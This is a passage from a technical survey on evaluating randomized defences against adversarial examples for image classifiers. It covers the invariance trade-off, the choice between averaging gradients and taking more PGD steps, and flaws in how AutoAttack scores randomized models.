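$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x) \quad \text{for all } \theta \text{ and } x$$

If this held exactly, every adversarial example for the undefended model would also fool the defended one. If the class scores also matched, the gradients would match too, and averaging a thousand draws would work no better than using one.

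A defence that an ordinary classifier tolerates without retraining, such as slight rescaling, probably does little to hinder an attacker. A stronger transformation requires retraining, which makes the classifier more nearly invariant to the transformation.

Gao and colleagues work this out for a problem whose input, x, is a single number. The two classes, y = −1 and y = +1, are equally common, and x is normally distributed around y with variance 1. Without a defence, the best classifier predicts the sign of x and is right 84.1% of the time. The attacker can move x by up to ε = 1, so they move it one unit towards the other class.

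The defence adds normally distributed noise θ with mean 1 and standard deviation σ = 1. Because the mean is 1, the noise shifts the inputs to the right on average as well as spreading them out. A classifier that still uses the sign of its input misclassifies many members of the −1 class, and its accuracy drops to 71.1%. Training on noisy inputs moves the boundary from 0 to 1 and brings accuracy back up to 76.0%. The defender then takes a vote over many draws of θ, which cancels out the noise, so the classifier again uses the sign of the original x.

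| Classifier | Right before the attack | Right after the attack | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 50% | 59.4% |
| Noise, no training | 71.1% | 50% | 70.4% |
| Noise, with training | 76.0% | 50% | 65.8% |
| Noise, training and a large vote | 84.1% | 50% | 59.4% |

Gao and colleagues call the last column robust accuracy. It rises when the noise is added, then falls back to its original value as the defender recovers the lost accuracy. (Their appendix gives 67.7% for untrained noise in one place, but the formula gives 70.4%, the figure they use elsewhere.)

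Their measure counts only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. The third column, which follows from their formulas, gives robust accuracy in the usual sense, as a share of all inputs, and it is 50% in every row. The noise made the classifier wrong on more inputs before the attack without protecting any inputs from it, so the inputs that survived became a larger share of a smaller group. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute this kind of "robustness" to errors that the defence introduces.

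With a weaker attacker (ε = 0.5), the most robust classifier depends on the measure used. After the attack, the undefended classifier is right on 69.1% of all inputs, the trained noisy one on 63.8% and the untrained noisy one on 60.9%. By the other measure, the untrained noisy classifier is still the most robust, at 85.6% compared with 82.2% for no defence. Interpreting an attack success rate for a randomized defence therefore requires its clean accuracy too.

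### How far the theorem reaches

Gao and colleagues turn the example into a theorem. They measure invariance as the probability that the defended classifier gives the same answer as the undefended one, and prove that as this probability rises, their version of robust accuracy strictly falls. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The defence only adds θ to the input, and the classifier compares the result with a boundary k.
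- Training can do nothing except move k.
- The defender takes a vote only after training, and the vote is large.
- The noise has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker has ε = 1.

The result is not an artefact of ε = 1, since the ranking is the same at 0.5. The other assumptions matter more.

In one dimension, the attacker's best move is towards the other class whatever θ turns out to be, so seeing θ in advance wouldn't change the direction. An image has thousands of colour values, and the best direction can vary from draw to draw. The one-dimensional model therefore leaves out the difficulty that averaging is meant to solve. It helps to explain why a randomized defence may offer little real protection, but not why plain PGD would find the weakness. Gao and colleagues found that averaging helped against smoothing with heavy noise even though their models were trained on that noise,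 so such training doesn't make gradients agree completely.

Training also does much less in the theorem than in practice. In the theorem, it only moves a boundary from 0 to 1 to correct for the shift in the inputs. Training a neural network on noisy images can change which features it relies on, and the retrained network may be harder to fool than the original. Gao and colleagues observed smoother perturbations when they attacked models trained on heavier noise, which they attributed to smoother gradients.

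Their tests on real images support part of the theorem. They took an existing CIFAR-10 network, added Gaussian noise to its inputs, and attacked it before and after training it on such noise. The attack used PGD with 100 steps and 20 draws per step, and had to make the network predict one particular wrong class.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean accuracy, before → after training | Attack success, before → after training |
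|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% → 83.6% | 52.1% → 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% → 77.9% | 1.1% → 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% → 71.1% | 0.0% → 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% → 56.7% | 0.0% → 12.3% |

At every noise level, training made the model more accurate and easier to attack, as the theorem predicts. Before training, its accuracy was 10.1%, about what guessing would achieve with ten classes. An attack can do little to change the answers of a model when they barely depend on the picture, and such a model is too inaccurate to deploy, so its resistance to attack before training is of little practical value.

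The "after" figures fit the theorem less well. In the one-dimensional model, a trained defence with a large vote returns to exactly the robustness it had without noise. Here the attack's success keeps falling as the noise increases, from 63.1% to 12.3%, even though all the models have had the training. The noisier models may really be more robust, or 100 steps may have been too few with a targeted objective and heavy noise. The table is not enough to distinguish these explanations, and the noisiest model had also lost a lot of accuracy.

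The results for BaRT are closer to the prediction. Gao and colleagues applied up to six of its 25 transformations to ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and ran 200 steps of APGD without averaging. Training the classifier on transformed images raised its accuracy above 90%, but the attack succeeded almost every time. They did not test the full set of transformations, because that would have required too much computation.

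Randomized smoothing is the clearest exception to the pattern. Its guarantee covers the voted answer of a model trained on noise, the stage at which, according to the theorem, all the protection disappears. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) accept randomized smoothing as an effective way to certify robustness, but otherwise find no evidence that random pre-processing works against a white-box attacker. They think such pre-processing can hinder an attacker limited to a few queries.

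A defence could also avoid the trade-off by varying its answers only under attack. Invariance requires the classifier to ignore θ on every input, including attacked ones, but accuracy on ordinary images requires this only for ordinary images. If a defence picks one of two accurate networks at random and no allowed change fools both, its answers are stable on ordinary photographs and vary only under attack. Gao and colleagues recommend that future defences aim for something like this, for example by combining models whose adversarial examples do not transfer from one to another. Their theorem does not rule out such a defence, but they did not test one. They suspect that the trade-off extends to DiffPure and to randomness inside the network, but they lacked the computing resources to test DiffPure and left randomness inside the network to future work.

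## When to average gradients and how many samples to take

An attacker can take small steps instead of averaging gradients. The step size and number of steps needed depend on how often the gradient from a single draw points the wrong way. A model of one colour value can give a rough estimate of both.

### One colour value as a random walk

As a hypothetical example, suppose that raising one colour value always helps the attacker, who may change it by up to 8/255 in either direction. Suppose also that the defence is so noisy that the gradient from one draw has the right sign only 55% of the time. At each step, plain PGD then moves the value up by α with probability p = 0.55 and down by α otherwise, and the projection keeps the total change within ±8/255.

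With α = 2/255 and a start at zero, the value can take nine positions. In the long run, each position is 0.55/0.45 = 1.22 times as likely as the one below it, so the value spends 22% of its time at the top and 4% at the bottom. Its long-run average is about +2.5/255, less than a third of the limit, and more steps don't improve it.

With α = 0.1/255, the average is about +7.5/255. The value still moves the wrong way on 45% of steps, but each mistake now costs very little. As long as the value rarely reaches the bottom edge, its average distance from the top is

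$$\alpha\,\frac{1-p}{2p-1}$$

which is 4.5 steps when p = 0.55. The disadvantage is speed. The value gains 0.01/255 per step on average, so it needs about 800 steps to climb from zero to the top.

The attacker could instead keep the step at 2/255 and average 20 draws before taking the sign. If the noise is Gaussian, the averaged gradient has the right sign about 71% of the time, and the value's long-run average is about +6.7/255. The value reaches the top after nine or ten steps, or roughly 190 gradients. This attack is faster than the one with tiny steps but settles a little farther from the top.

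### How many small steps one averaged step is worth

Suppose the gradient from one draw has mean μ and a much larger standard deviation σ. For Gaussian noise, the excess of right signs over wrong ones is then approximately

$$2p-1 \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

Averaging m draws divides σ by √m, so it multiplies this excess by √m. If the attacker also makes the step √m times larger, each step makes m times as much progress on average but uses m gradients, so progress per gradient is unchanged. The total variance of the random movement is also unchanged for the same gradient budget. Variance per step grows with the square of the step size, so it is m times larger, but the attacker takes only 1/m as many steps.

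When gradients are very noisy, EOT-m with a step √m times larger needs about as many gradients as plain PGD with more, smaller steps. In the example, a plain step of 0.3/255 raises the value by 0.030/255 per gradient, and it settles about 1.35/255 below the top. With 20 draws and a step of 1.34/255, the value rises by 0.029/255 per gradient and settles 0.9/255 below the top. Gao and colleagues plotted nearly identical curves for the discontinuous activation, as we would expect from this argument.

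The rule stops working when the noise is mild. If a single draw gives the right sign 99% of the time, averaging ten draws can hardly improve the direction. The attacker would do better to use the other nine gradients for further steps, since the best direction shifts as the image changes.

### Where more steps cannot replace averaging

The argument so far assumes that the noise is symmetric, so the more frequent sign is also the sign of the mean, but real gradients can be skewed. If a gradient entry is +1 on 60% of draws and −3 on the other 40%, its mean is −0.6. Over many steps, plain PGD raises the colour value, because it takes the sign of each draw separately and a gradient of −3 moves the value no further than one of −1. An attack that averages enough draws before taking the sign lowers the value. Smaller steps don't remove this disagreement, because they only make plain PGD follow the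 more frequent sign more consistently.

The sizes that the sign function throws away can be exactly what the attacker needs. Suppose a defence picks one of two classifiers with equal probability, and the attacker controls a single number d between −1 and 1. Each classifier has a margin, which is its score for the true class minus its score for the best wrong class, and it makes an error when the margin is negative. Let the margins be

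$$1-2d \quad\text{and}\quad 1+2d$$

The first classifier errs when d is above 0.5 and the second when d is below −0.5. No value of d makes both err, so the best attack causes an error half the time.

Plain PGD raises d whenever it draws the first classifier and lowers d whenever it draws the second. Both are equally likely, so d moves up and down at random and spends about the same amount of time in every part of its range. It is above 0.5 or below −0.5 about half the time, and the defence gets half its answers wrong there, so the average error is 25% no matter how many steps PGD takes.

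Now let the attacker average the gradient of the loss, using log(1 + e^(−margin)), which is cross-entropy for two classes. The averaged gradient is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1-2d}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{1+2d}}$$

The averaged gradient is positive when d is above zero and negative when d is below zero, so from almost any random start the attack moves to the nearer end of the range and reaches the full 50% error. At exactly zero the two terms cancel, so an attack that starts from the unaltered image doesn't move. Averaging works because the classifier that is closer to an error has the larger gradient. At d = 1, the first classifier's gradient is 15 times the second's, so an average of ten draws has the wrong sign only if all ten pick the second classifier, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening at each step. With steps of 0.1, a run of 100 steps with ten draws each would almost always reach 50% error,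 while 1,000 plain steps, which use the same number of gradients, would still average about 25%.

The plain attack could succeed here if the attacker tested every intermediate d on new draws, because d moves along a single line and keeps passing through good values. The attack would be much less likely to reach a good image by chance if many classifiers pulled thousands of colour values in different directions.

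It also matters which quantity the attacker averages. The average of the two margins is 1 for every d, so its gradient is zero. This is the right result if the defence averages the margins before classifying, because it then classifies correctly for every d and no adversarial example exists. But if the defence picks one classifier per query, an attack on the average margin would make it look perfectly robust when its true accuracy under attack is 50%.

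Published attacks differ on this point. Athalye and colleagues put the expectation on the classifier's output and justify averaging by the fact that the gradient of an expectation equals the expectation of the gradient:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\,f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\nabla f(t(x))$$

Gao and colleagues' averaged PGD takes the expectation of the loss instead. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) points out that averaging the loss does not exactly match the decision rule of the defences it attacks, which average the outputs first. The same identity justifies averaging gradients in both cases, but the two objectives can lead to different images. Averaging the loss is also not always enough, as the result for random ensembles showed.

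### What happened when the noise increased

Gao and colleagues tested seven numbers of steps, from 10 to 1,000, with 1, 5, 10 or 20 draws per step. For each combination, they tried step sizes of 0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and reported the best result. The attacks had the usual limit of 8/255 and no restarts. The defended model's predictions were decided by a vote over 500 draws, so chance had little effect on the results.

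The less random defence was BaRT's noise injection, which adds noise of a randomly chosen type, such as Gaussian noise or scattered black and white pixels, at a random strength. Averaging added little here: even when the attack had to produce one particular wrong class, 100 plain steps and ten steps with ten draws each both succeeded on nearly every image. As with the rotation test, this result doesn't show which attack is stronger, but this amount of randomness clearly did not stop plain PGD.

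Randomized smoothing was a more informative test because the attacks' success rates could differ. The targeted attacks ran against ImageNet models that other researchers had trained with Gaussian noise. At a noise standard deviation of 0.25, plain PGD did well if it ran for enough steps. At 0.5, averaging was better for any fixed number of gradients. With 1,000 gradients per image, PGD-100 with EOT-10 succeeded on 40.3% of images and PGD-1,000 with EOT-1 succeeded on 34.8%.

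With 1,000 test images, each of these percentages has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 5.5 points. But by the random-walk argument, the two attacks should perform about equally if each has a suitable step size. The plain attack may have needed a step smaller than 0.5/255, the smallest in the sweep. For an averaged attack with ten draws and a step of 1/255, the matching plain step would be about 0.3/255. For averaged steps of 2/255 or 4/255, it would be within the range tested. The gradients may also have been skewed, which no step size would fix. Gao and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately, so the result is good evidence that averaging helped in this sweep, but weaker evidence that plain PGD could not have matched it.

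Their results for different step sizes fit the random-walk explanation. In the targeted tests with a standard deviation of 0.25, plain PGD did better with small steps, while the averaged attack needed larger ones. They suspect that averaging makes the gradient reliable enough for a larger step. Using one step size for both attacks can therefore bias a comparison towards either one. With a step size of 4/255, plain PGD moves a colour value across a quarter of its allowed range on the basis of a single random draw. With a step size of 0.5/255, a ten-step averaged attack can move a value by at most 5/255, so it may run out of steps before it reaches the edge of that range.

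Averaging helped targeted attacks more than untargeted ones. A targeted attack has to reach one class out of 1,000, and Gao and colleagues think this stricter goal benefits more from an accurate gradient. The altered images are consistent with this. With the same number of gradients, averaging produced slightly smoother perturbations, and the difference was clearer with heavier noise and in targeted attacks. So even if averaging doesn't help an untargeted attack on a defence, it may still help a targeted one.

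### How many draws other tests needed

There is no standard number of draws. *Stochastic Security* (2020) puts the usual number at 10 to 30. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019), which defends a network by switching at random between paths through it, used ten after a pilot study found no significant gain from more. Running a pilot study is a reasonable way to choose the number, but the result applies only to the defences and attack settings tested.

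Sometimes averaging even ten or more draws works no better than using one. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* ran 100-step PGD against its own defence with up to 100 draws per step. CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack was 54.0% without averaging, 54.4% with ten draws, and 54.6% with 50 or 100. The gradient probably varies little between draws, because the defence adds its noise near the end of the network and its training penalizes differences between the outputs with and without noise.

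The same test shows that averaging can make an attack weaker. The defence can refuse to answer when too few of its 100 random predictions agree. With this option on, its accuracy on the images it accepted from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, was 47.8% under plain PGD and 54.0% under PGD with gradients averaged over ten draws per step. Neither attack was designed to get past the refusal rule, so there is no reason to expect a better gradient to lower this accuracy. Running only the averaged attack would have overstated it by about six points.

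*DRIFT* reports the opposite for its own defence. The defence's accuracy under PGD fell at every perturbation limit when the attack went from five draws to ten, and again from ten to 20. The second increase reduced accuracy by only 1.06 points at a limit of 1/255, but by 6.34 points at the usual limit of 8/255, where the total drop from five draws to 20 was about 19 points. A result with five draws at 8/255 would have greatly overstated the defence's robustness, and nothing suggests that accuracy had stopped falling at 20. The right number of draws can evidently depend on the perturbation limit as well as the defence.

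In July 2026, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compared 1, 5 and 10 draws for diffusion purifiers. Its attack creates the altered images on DDIM, a purifier that needs less compute, shortened to three denoising steps, then tries them on other defences. It does not compute gradients through DiffPure. The attack takes 40 steps of 1/255 with a limit of 4/255. The tests used ImageNet-style images that every system classified correctly before the attack.

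| Defence under test | Success with 1 draw | 5 draws | 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 87.6% | 89.2% |
| Mean filter | 86.6% | 94.2% | 95.4% |
| JPEG compression | 67.4% | 82.2% | 84.8% |
| DiffPure | 49.0% | 63.6% | 67.4% |
| Time per image | 2.2 min | 2.3 min | 21.4 min |

The paper uses five draws by default and calls the gain from using ten marginal. For DiffPure, though, the gain was 3.8 points, the largest of the four, so the attack was not yet at full strength with five draws.

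The first row is the most surprising, because the classifier alone has no randomness yet shows the largest gain from averaging, 20.2 points from one draw to ten. The attacker averaged only over the randomness in the DDIM purifier used to create the images. Averaging presumably made the images depend less on particular draws of that purifier, and they worked better in every row. The figures for DiffPure therefore don't measure how many draws an attacker would need when computing gradients through DiffPure itself.

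The table also doesn't show that averaging is better than taking more steps. All three attacks took 40 steps, so they used 40, 200 and 400 gradients per image, and the paper did not try 200 plain steps. The step size also put the single-draw attack at a disadvantage. A step of 1/255 within a limit of 4/255 is as coarse as the 2/255 step in the random-walk example, where plain PGD achieved less than a third of the allowed change. A fairer test would have given plain PGD 200 or 400 steps of less than half the size. *DRIFT* also kept its other settings fixed, so its attack with 20 draws used four times as many gradients as its attack with five.

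Five draws took almost no longer than one, because the graphics processor could handle them in parallel. Ten did not fit efficiently into its memory, and the time rose to 21.4 minutes, close to what ten separate single-draw runs would take. Averaging two groups of five would presumably have taken less than five minutes. Gao and colleagues point out that extra draws take extra time only once the processor can't hold them all together. Extra steps always take extra time, because each one starts where the previous one ended.

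### Choosing the three settings together

An evaluator can use the random walk to find sensible starting values, then adjust them by experiment.

1. **Match the average to the defence.** If the deployed system averages its scores before answering, the attack should average the scores and then compute the loss. If the system answers from one draw, averaging the loss is the better start. For a vote, neither is exact, so it is worth trying both.

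2. **Measure the noise.** On a few images outside the test set, the evaluator computes a reference gradient from several hundred draws, then checks how often gradients from new single draws have the same sign. This estimates p. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* measures the share of matching signs too, along with the variance and the cosine similarity of the gradients, and reports that the three are highly correlated. The reference and the single draws must be separate. With 100 draws of pure noise, each draw agrees with the sign of their own average about 53% of the time, which could pass for a weak signal. Entries with a large average gradient should count for more, since the attacker loses little by getting the others wrong. It is best to repeat the measurement partway through an attack, because the noise may differ there.

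3. **Check for skew.** The evaluator also compares the more frequent sign of each entry with the sign of its mean. If they often disagree where the mean is large, plain PGD is following the wrong direction and the attack needs averaging, however many steps it takes.

4. **Set the step size and number of steps.** For a limit of 8/255, suppose the evaluator wants the colour value to settle within 0.8/255 of the right edge, on average, and to have time to cross the whole range from the wrong edge. The random walk then gives these values:

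| Single-draw sign is right | Draws per step | Largest step | Steps | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 1.1/255 | 38 | 38 |
| 55% | 1 | 0.18/255 | 900 | 900 |
| 55% | 5 | 0.45/255 | 160 | 800 |
| 55% | 20 | 1.2/255 | 32 | 640 |
| 51% | 1 | 0.033/255 | 24,500 | 24,500 |

The table gives minimums for one colour value whose best direction never changes. On a real image, the direction changes as the other values move, so an attack needs more steps, and averaging very many gradients over only a few steps is a poor choice. The table is more useful for showing how quickly the required computation grows with the noise. With mild noise, ordinary PGD settings are enough. If a single draw is right only 51% of the time, 1,000 plain steps are far too few, and their failure would be little evidence of robustness.

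5. **Use the available memory.** If the processor can handle five draws in about the time of one, five draws per step are almost free, and the evaluator should take them unless the gradients hardly vary. Beyond that, extra draws and extra steps compete for the same time.

6. **Compare attacks with equal budgets.** Still on images outside the test set, the evaluator runs plain PGD and at least two averaged versions with the same number of gradients, giving each its own step size. Multiplying the plain step by √m is a good first guess for the averaged one, and half and double that value are worth trying too. The evaluator then doubles the steps and the draws separately. If doubling the draws lowers accuracy and doubling the steps doesn't, the gradient was too noisy or skewed. If only the steps help, the attack was stopping too early.

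7. **Keep the best image, and score it separately.** A noisy attack may pass through a good image and leave it again. A tutorial for a software library, SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, attacks the discontinuous activation with 100 steps of PGD. A version that returned the last image fooled the model on none of five photographs, a version that kept the best image fooled it on two, and averaging 300 nearby samples at each step fooled it on four. Five photographs are too few to estimate a success rate, and that model always gives the same answer for the same image. With a randomized model, choosing and scoring need separate draws, and scoring can need many more of them than the gradient. *Stochastic Security* found that its defence's averaged answer was stable enough only with about 150. If plain and averaged PGD succeed on different images, the evaluator should keep the better result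 for each image, chosen in the same way, before the final scoring.

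## How AutoAttack treats a randomized model

Tuning PGD by hand means choosing a step size, a number of steps and a number of draws for each defence. AutoAttack fixes the number of steps and draws in advance, and its main component, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size according to how the loss changes. AutoAttack then checks whether each altered image fools the model. For a given image, the loss and the result of this check are always the same on a deterministic model but can vary between draws on a randomized one, so AutoAttack can treat a lucky draw as progress or count it as a success.

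### How APGD sets its step size

Croce and Hein designed APGD after finding that PGD with a fixed step size soon stops improving. They ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes on four deterministic models. The loss levelled off early except at very small step sizes, which gave no better final results. They concluded that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

APGD starts with a step of 2ε, which is 16/255 under the usual limit and as wide as the whole allowed range. Each step takes an ordinary PGD move and mixes in part of the previous one:

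$$z_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha_t\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + 0.75\,(z_{t+1}-x_t) + 0.25\,(x_t - x_{t-1})\big)$$

This mixing is called momentum. If a colour value has just risen by 4/255 and the gradient now reverses, a step of 4/255 lowers the value by only 2/255. Momentum also averages over a defence's random draws, because each move depends partly on earlier gradients. The weights on those earlier gradients shrink so quickly, though, that the effect is about the same as averaging 1.7 draws.

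APGD remembers the image with the highest loss so far. In a run of 100 steps, it reviews its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, APGD restarts from the best image it has found so far. The large early steps explore the allowed set, and the smaller later steps refine the best result.

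APGD works well on deterministic models. Croce and Hein compared it with six versions of PGD on 43 models, giving every attack 100 steps and five restarts. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD did better than the best of the six on 32 models. On most of the models where it did worse, the largest fixed step worked best, which Croce and Hein attribute to masked gradients.

### The DLR loss, FAB and Square

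AutoAttack runs APGD with two losses because cross-entropy can fail on a very confident model. The other loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), uses the model's raw class scores, or logits, before the model turns them into probabilities. If $s_y$ is the score of the true class and $s_{(1)} \geq s_{(2)} \geq s_{(3)}$ are the three highest scores, then

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{s_y - \max_{i\neq y} s_i}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}}$$

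Suppose the true class scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 4. The DLR loss is −2/6, or about −0.33, and it becomes positive once another class overtakes the true one. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the loss unchanged, but makes the model so confident that the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero. Croce and Hein found a real case of this on a CIFAR-10 model with 81.3% clean accuracy. APGD with cross-entropy left it at 79.7%, while APGD with a targeted form of DLR reduced it to 41.2%. The targeted form compares the true class with one chosen wrong class and changes the denominator to

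$$s_{(1)} - \frac{s_{(3)}+s_{(4)}}{2}$$

AutoAttack's other two attacks are FAB and Square. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within the limit. Square makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help the attack. It uses only the model's scores, so it can still work when gradients are useless.

### What the two versions contain

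| Attack | Standard version | Rand version |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 100 steps, one draw per step | 100 steps, 20 draws per step |
| APGD with DLR | Nine target classes, 100 steps each, one draw per step | Untargeted, 100 steps, 20 draws per step |
| FAB | Nine target classes, 100 steps each | Not included |
| Square | 5,000 queries | Not included |

APGD runs without extra restarts in both versions. The rand version can use up to 4,000 gradients per image, while the two APGD attacks in the standard version use at most 1,000. Each attack runs only on images on which the earlier ones failed.

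Croce and Hein's 2020 experiments on randomized models included Square, but it was weak and needed a lot of computation, which may explain why the rand version drops it. They changed Square to keep a patch only if it lowered its target loss on average over 20 forward passes. Each query then took 20 times as much computation, so they cut the number of queries to 1,000. On an ensemble of residual networks called En5RN, Square still left 78.6% accuracy, barely below the clean 82.4%, while APGD with cross-entropy reduced it to 48.8%.

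Without Square, the rand version also loses a warning that Croce and colleagues added to AutoAttack. The warning appears when Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished, which suggests that the gradients were misleading.

Leaving out FAB also makes sense because it stops at or very near the boundary between two classes, where a small random variation in the model is enough to restore the right answer. An attack on a randomized model has to push the image well past that boundary.

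Later versions of AutoAttack automatically check whether a model is random. The program runs the model on a first batch of unaltered images, 250 by default, and warns the user if the model appears to be random, but it doesn't switch versions or stop the evaluation. It skips the check when the user has chosen the rand version, so it can't catch a deterministic model being tested with rand by mistake.

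### The 2020 results on randomized defences

Croce and Hein reported nine results for randomized models on CIFAR-10. These four show the pattern, all with a perturbation limit of 8/255. ME-Net hides random pixels and reconstructs them, and JEM is an energy-based classifier. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked images.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | AutoAttack | Inventors' figure |
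|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| En5RN | 82.4% | 48.8% | 49.4% | 45.6% | 51.5% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 84.9% | 30.1% | 31.9% | 26.3% | 52.8% |
| ME-Net | 87.2% | 21.5% | 24.3% | 18.2% | 40.8% |
| JEM-10 | 91.0% | 11.7% | 15.9% | 9.9% | 47.6% |

In all nine cases, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the defences' inventors had reported, by more than ten percentage points in seven of them. Croce and Hein concluded that AutoAttack was also suitable for randomized defences.

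The nine results are weaker evidence for that than they appear, because six of them come from three versions of JEM at two perturbation limits. Croce and Hein thought JEM's randomness had little influence, so they attacked one version without averaging and reused the altered images on the other two. Only the three results for En5RN and ME-Net come from APGD with averaged gradients. They show that AutoAttack was stronger than the tests run by the defences' inventors, but not that it came close to the best possible attack.

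Cross-entropy beat DLR in all nine cases, whereas the targeted DLR attack was usually the strongest component on deterministic CIFAR-10 models. Croce and Hein point out that increasing cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the true class, which helps when misclassification on a single random draw isn't enough.

### What noise does to APGD's decisions

Croce and Hein describe averaging over 20 draws to compute the direction of each step. APGD also compares losses to determine when to halve its step size and which image to keep. If it measures each loss with a single draw, these comparisons are much noisier than the averaged direction.

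Suppose every step raises the loss slightly. Noise in the loss readings can easily make some of these steps appear to lower it. If the noise is Gaussian, a step has to raise the true loss by about 0.95 standard deviations of a single reading for the increase to show up 75% of the time. With smaller gains, APGD will tend to halve the step size even though every step raises the true loss. Averaging 20 draws per reading would reduce the required gain to about 0.21 of the single-draw standard deviation.

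APGD can still work if it halves its step size too early. If it halves at every checkpoint, the step size reaches 1/255 after iteration 70 and keeps shrinking. In the random-walk example, where the sign from a single draw is right 55% of the time and the attacker averages 20 draws, a step size of about 1.2/255 needed 32 iterations. APGD's last 30 iterations are roughly in that range. When the sign was right only 51% of the time, the random walk needed far more computation than APGD's fixed budget allows.

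The opposite error is also possible. A loss that is high only by chance can set a new record, so the second halving condition is not met even though the attack has stalled.

Returning to the best image is riskier. Suppose APGD visits 22 images with the same true loss and takes one noisy reading of each. On average, the highest reading will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the true loss. APGD doesn't measure that image again, so a later image with a higher true loss may not exceed that reading. When APGD next halves its step size, it returns to the image with the highest reading and loses the progress it has made since.

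The same problem affects the test for misclassification. If the model gets an altered image wrong on 20% of draws, an attack that checks one draw after each of 100 steps will almost certainly see an error. It may keep the image because of a single error, even though the model classifies it correctly on 80% of fresh draws.

### How one wrong answer can settle an image's fate

Liu and colleagues found this flaw in the code that combines AutoAttack's components. After each attack, the program runs the model on the altered image and counts a single wrong answer as success. It then keeps that image and skips the remaining attacks. If no attack succeeds, it returns the original image.

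In a hypothetical case, the model always classifies an image correctly when it is unaltered. APGD with cross-entropy produces a version that fools the model on 20% of draws, and APGD with DLR would produce one that fools it on 70%.

| What happens in the rand version | Probability | Image that AutoAttack returns | Model is right on a fresh draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model errs after the cross-entropy attack | 20% | Cross-entropy version | 80% |
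| Model survives that attack but errs after the DLR attack | 56% | DLR version | 30% |
| Model survives both | 24% | Original image | 100% |

Over many such images, AutoAttack would report 24% robust accuracy, while the true single-draw accuracy against the more effective altered image is 30%. AutoAttack's score is too low because the model had two chances to make an error on each image, and a single error counted as a failure.

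If the evaluator takes the returned images and runs the model on them again, the average accuracy is

$$0.20\times 0.80 + 0.56\times 0.30 + 0.24\times 1 = 0.568$$

The fresh score is about 57%, far above 30%, because the scored images include weak ones that happened to succeed once and originals from cases where the better attack failed by chance. Fresh draws remove the bias in scoring, but they can't recover a strong altered image that the program has discarded.

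Chance can affect the result even before an attack starts. AutoAttack first runs the model once on each unaltered image and attacks only the images the model classifies correctly. An image that the model misclassifies on 5% of random draws therefore has a 5% chance of being counted as broken without an attack. If that happens, AutoAttack returns the image unaltered, and the model will usually classify it correctly when run again.

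More attacks mean more opportunities for these errors. Suppose the model classifies 95% of draws correctly whatever the attack does. The rand version checks the original image once and the result of each of its two attacks once, so the model passes all three checks about 86% of the time. The standard version makes five checks, and the model passes them all only about 77% of the time. The standard version would therefore look stronger, although neither version's attacks had any effect.

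An attack can also return a weak image because that image happened to do well on one random draw of the model during the search. This raises the robust accuracy AutoAttack reports, so in a real evaluation the overall figure could be too high or too low.

### The repair and its measured effect

Liu and colleagues evaluated each candidate 20 times instead of once and kept the candidate with the lowest accuracy. In the hypothetical case, they would almost always pick the DLR version, and scoring it on fresh draws would give the correct 30%.

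They tested the repair with the rand version on three diffusion purifiers for CIFAR-10. One was DiffPure, and the other two used the same framework with different diffusion models: DDPM, which adds fresh noise while cleaning the image, and DDIM, which adds noise only at the start. They used both the usual ℓ∞ limit and an ℓ2 limit, which caps the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of squared changes).

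| Defence | ℓ∞, original AutoAttack | ℓ∞, repaired | ℓ2, original AutoAttack | ℓ2, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.11% | 56.25% | 81.84% | 76.37% |
| DDPM purifier | 57.81% | 46.88% | 71.68% | 71.09% |
| DDIM purifier | 50.20% | 40.62% | 77.15% | 70.70% |

The repair lowered accuracy in all six comparisons, by between 0.6 and 10.9 percentage points, and brought AutoAttack's results close to those of PGD with averaged gradients. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 512 images. If each image was scored on one random draw, the model's randomness could change the difference between two runs by a few points. That could explain the smallest drop but is unlikely to explain all six.

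The direction of the change suggests that the original figures came from rerunning the model on the returned images. AutoAttack's own count of successes also includes lucky errors, so a stricter selection rule could have raised that count instead of lowering it.

In their 2020 experiments, Croce and Hein used a better rule than the one Liu and colleagues found in the published code. They ran the model five times on the result of each attack, chose the altered image that it misclassified most often, and computed accuracy on the chosen images. Five runs give only a rough estimate of how often the model misclassifies an image, but a much better one than a single run.

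Even with the repair, luck can still affect a choice based on 20 draws, so an evaluator needs new draws for the final score. Liu and colleagues identify faulty lines only in the code that combines the attacks, so correcting them does not change APGD's own noisy comparisons. They published their repair as a separate copy of the code, so a paper reporting a "rand AutoAttack" score should state which copy it used.

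### Why DiffPure's inventors ran both versions

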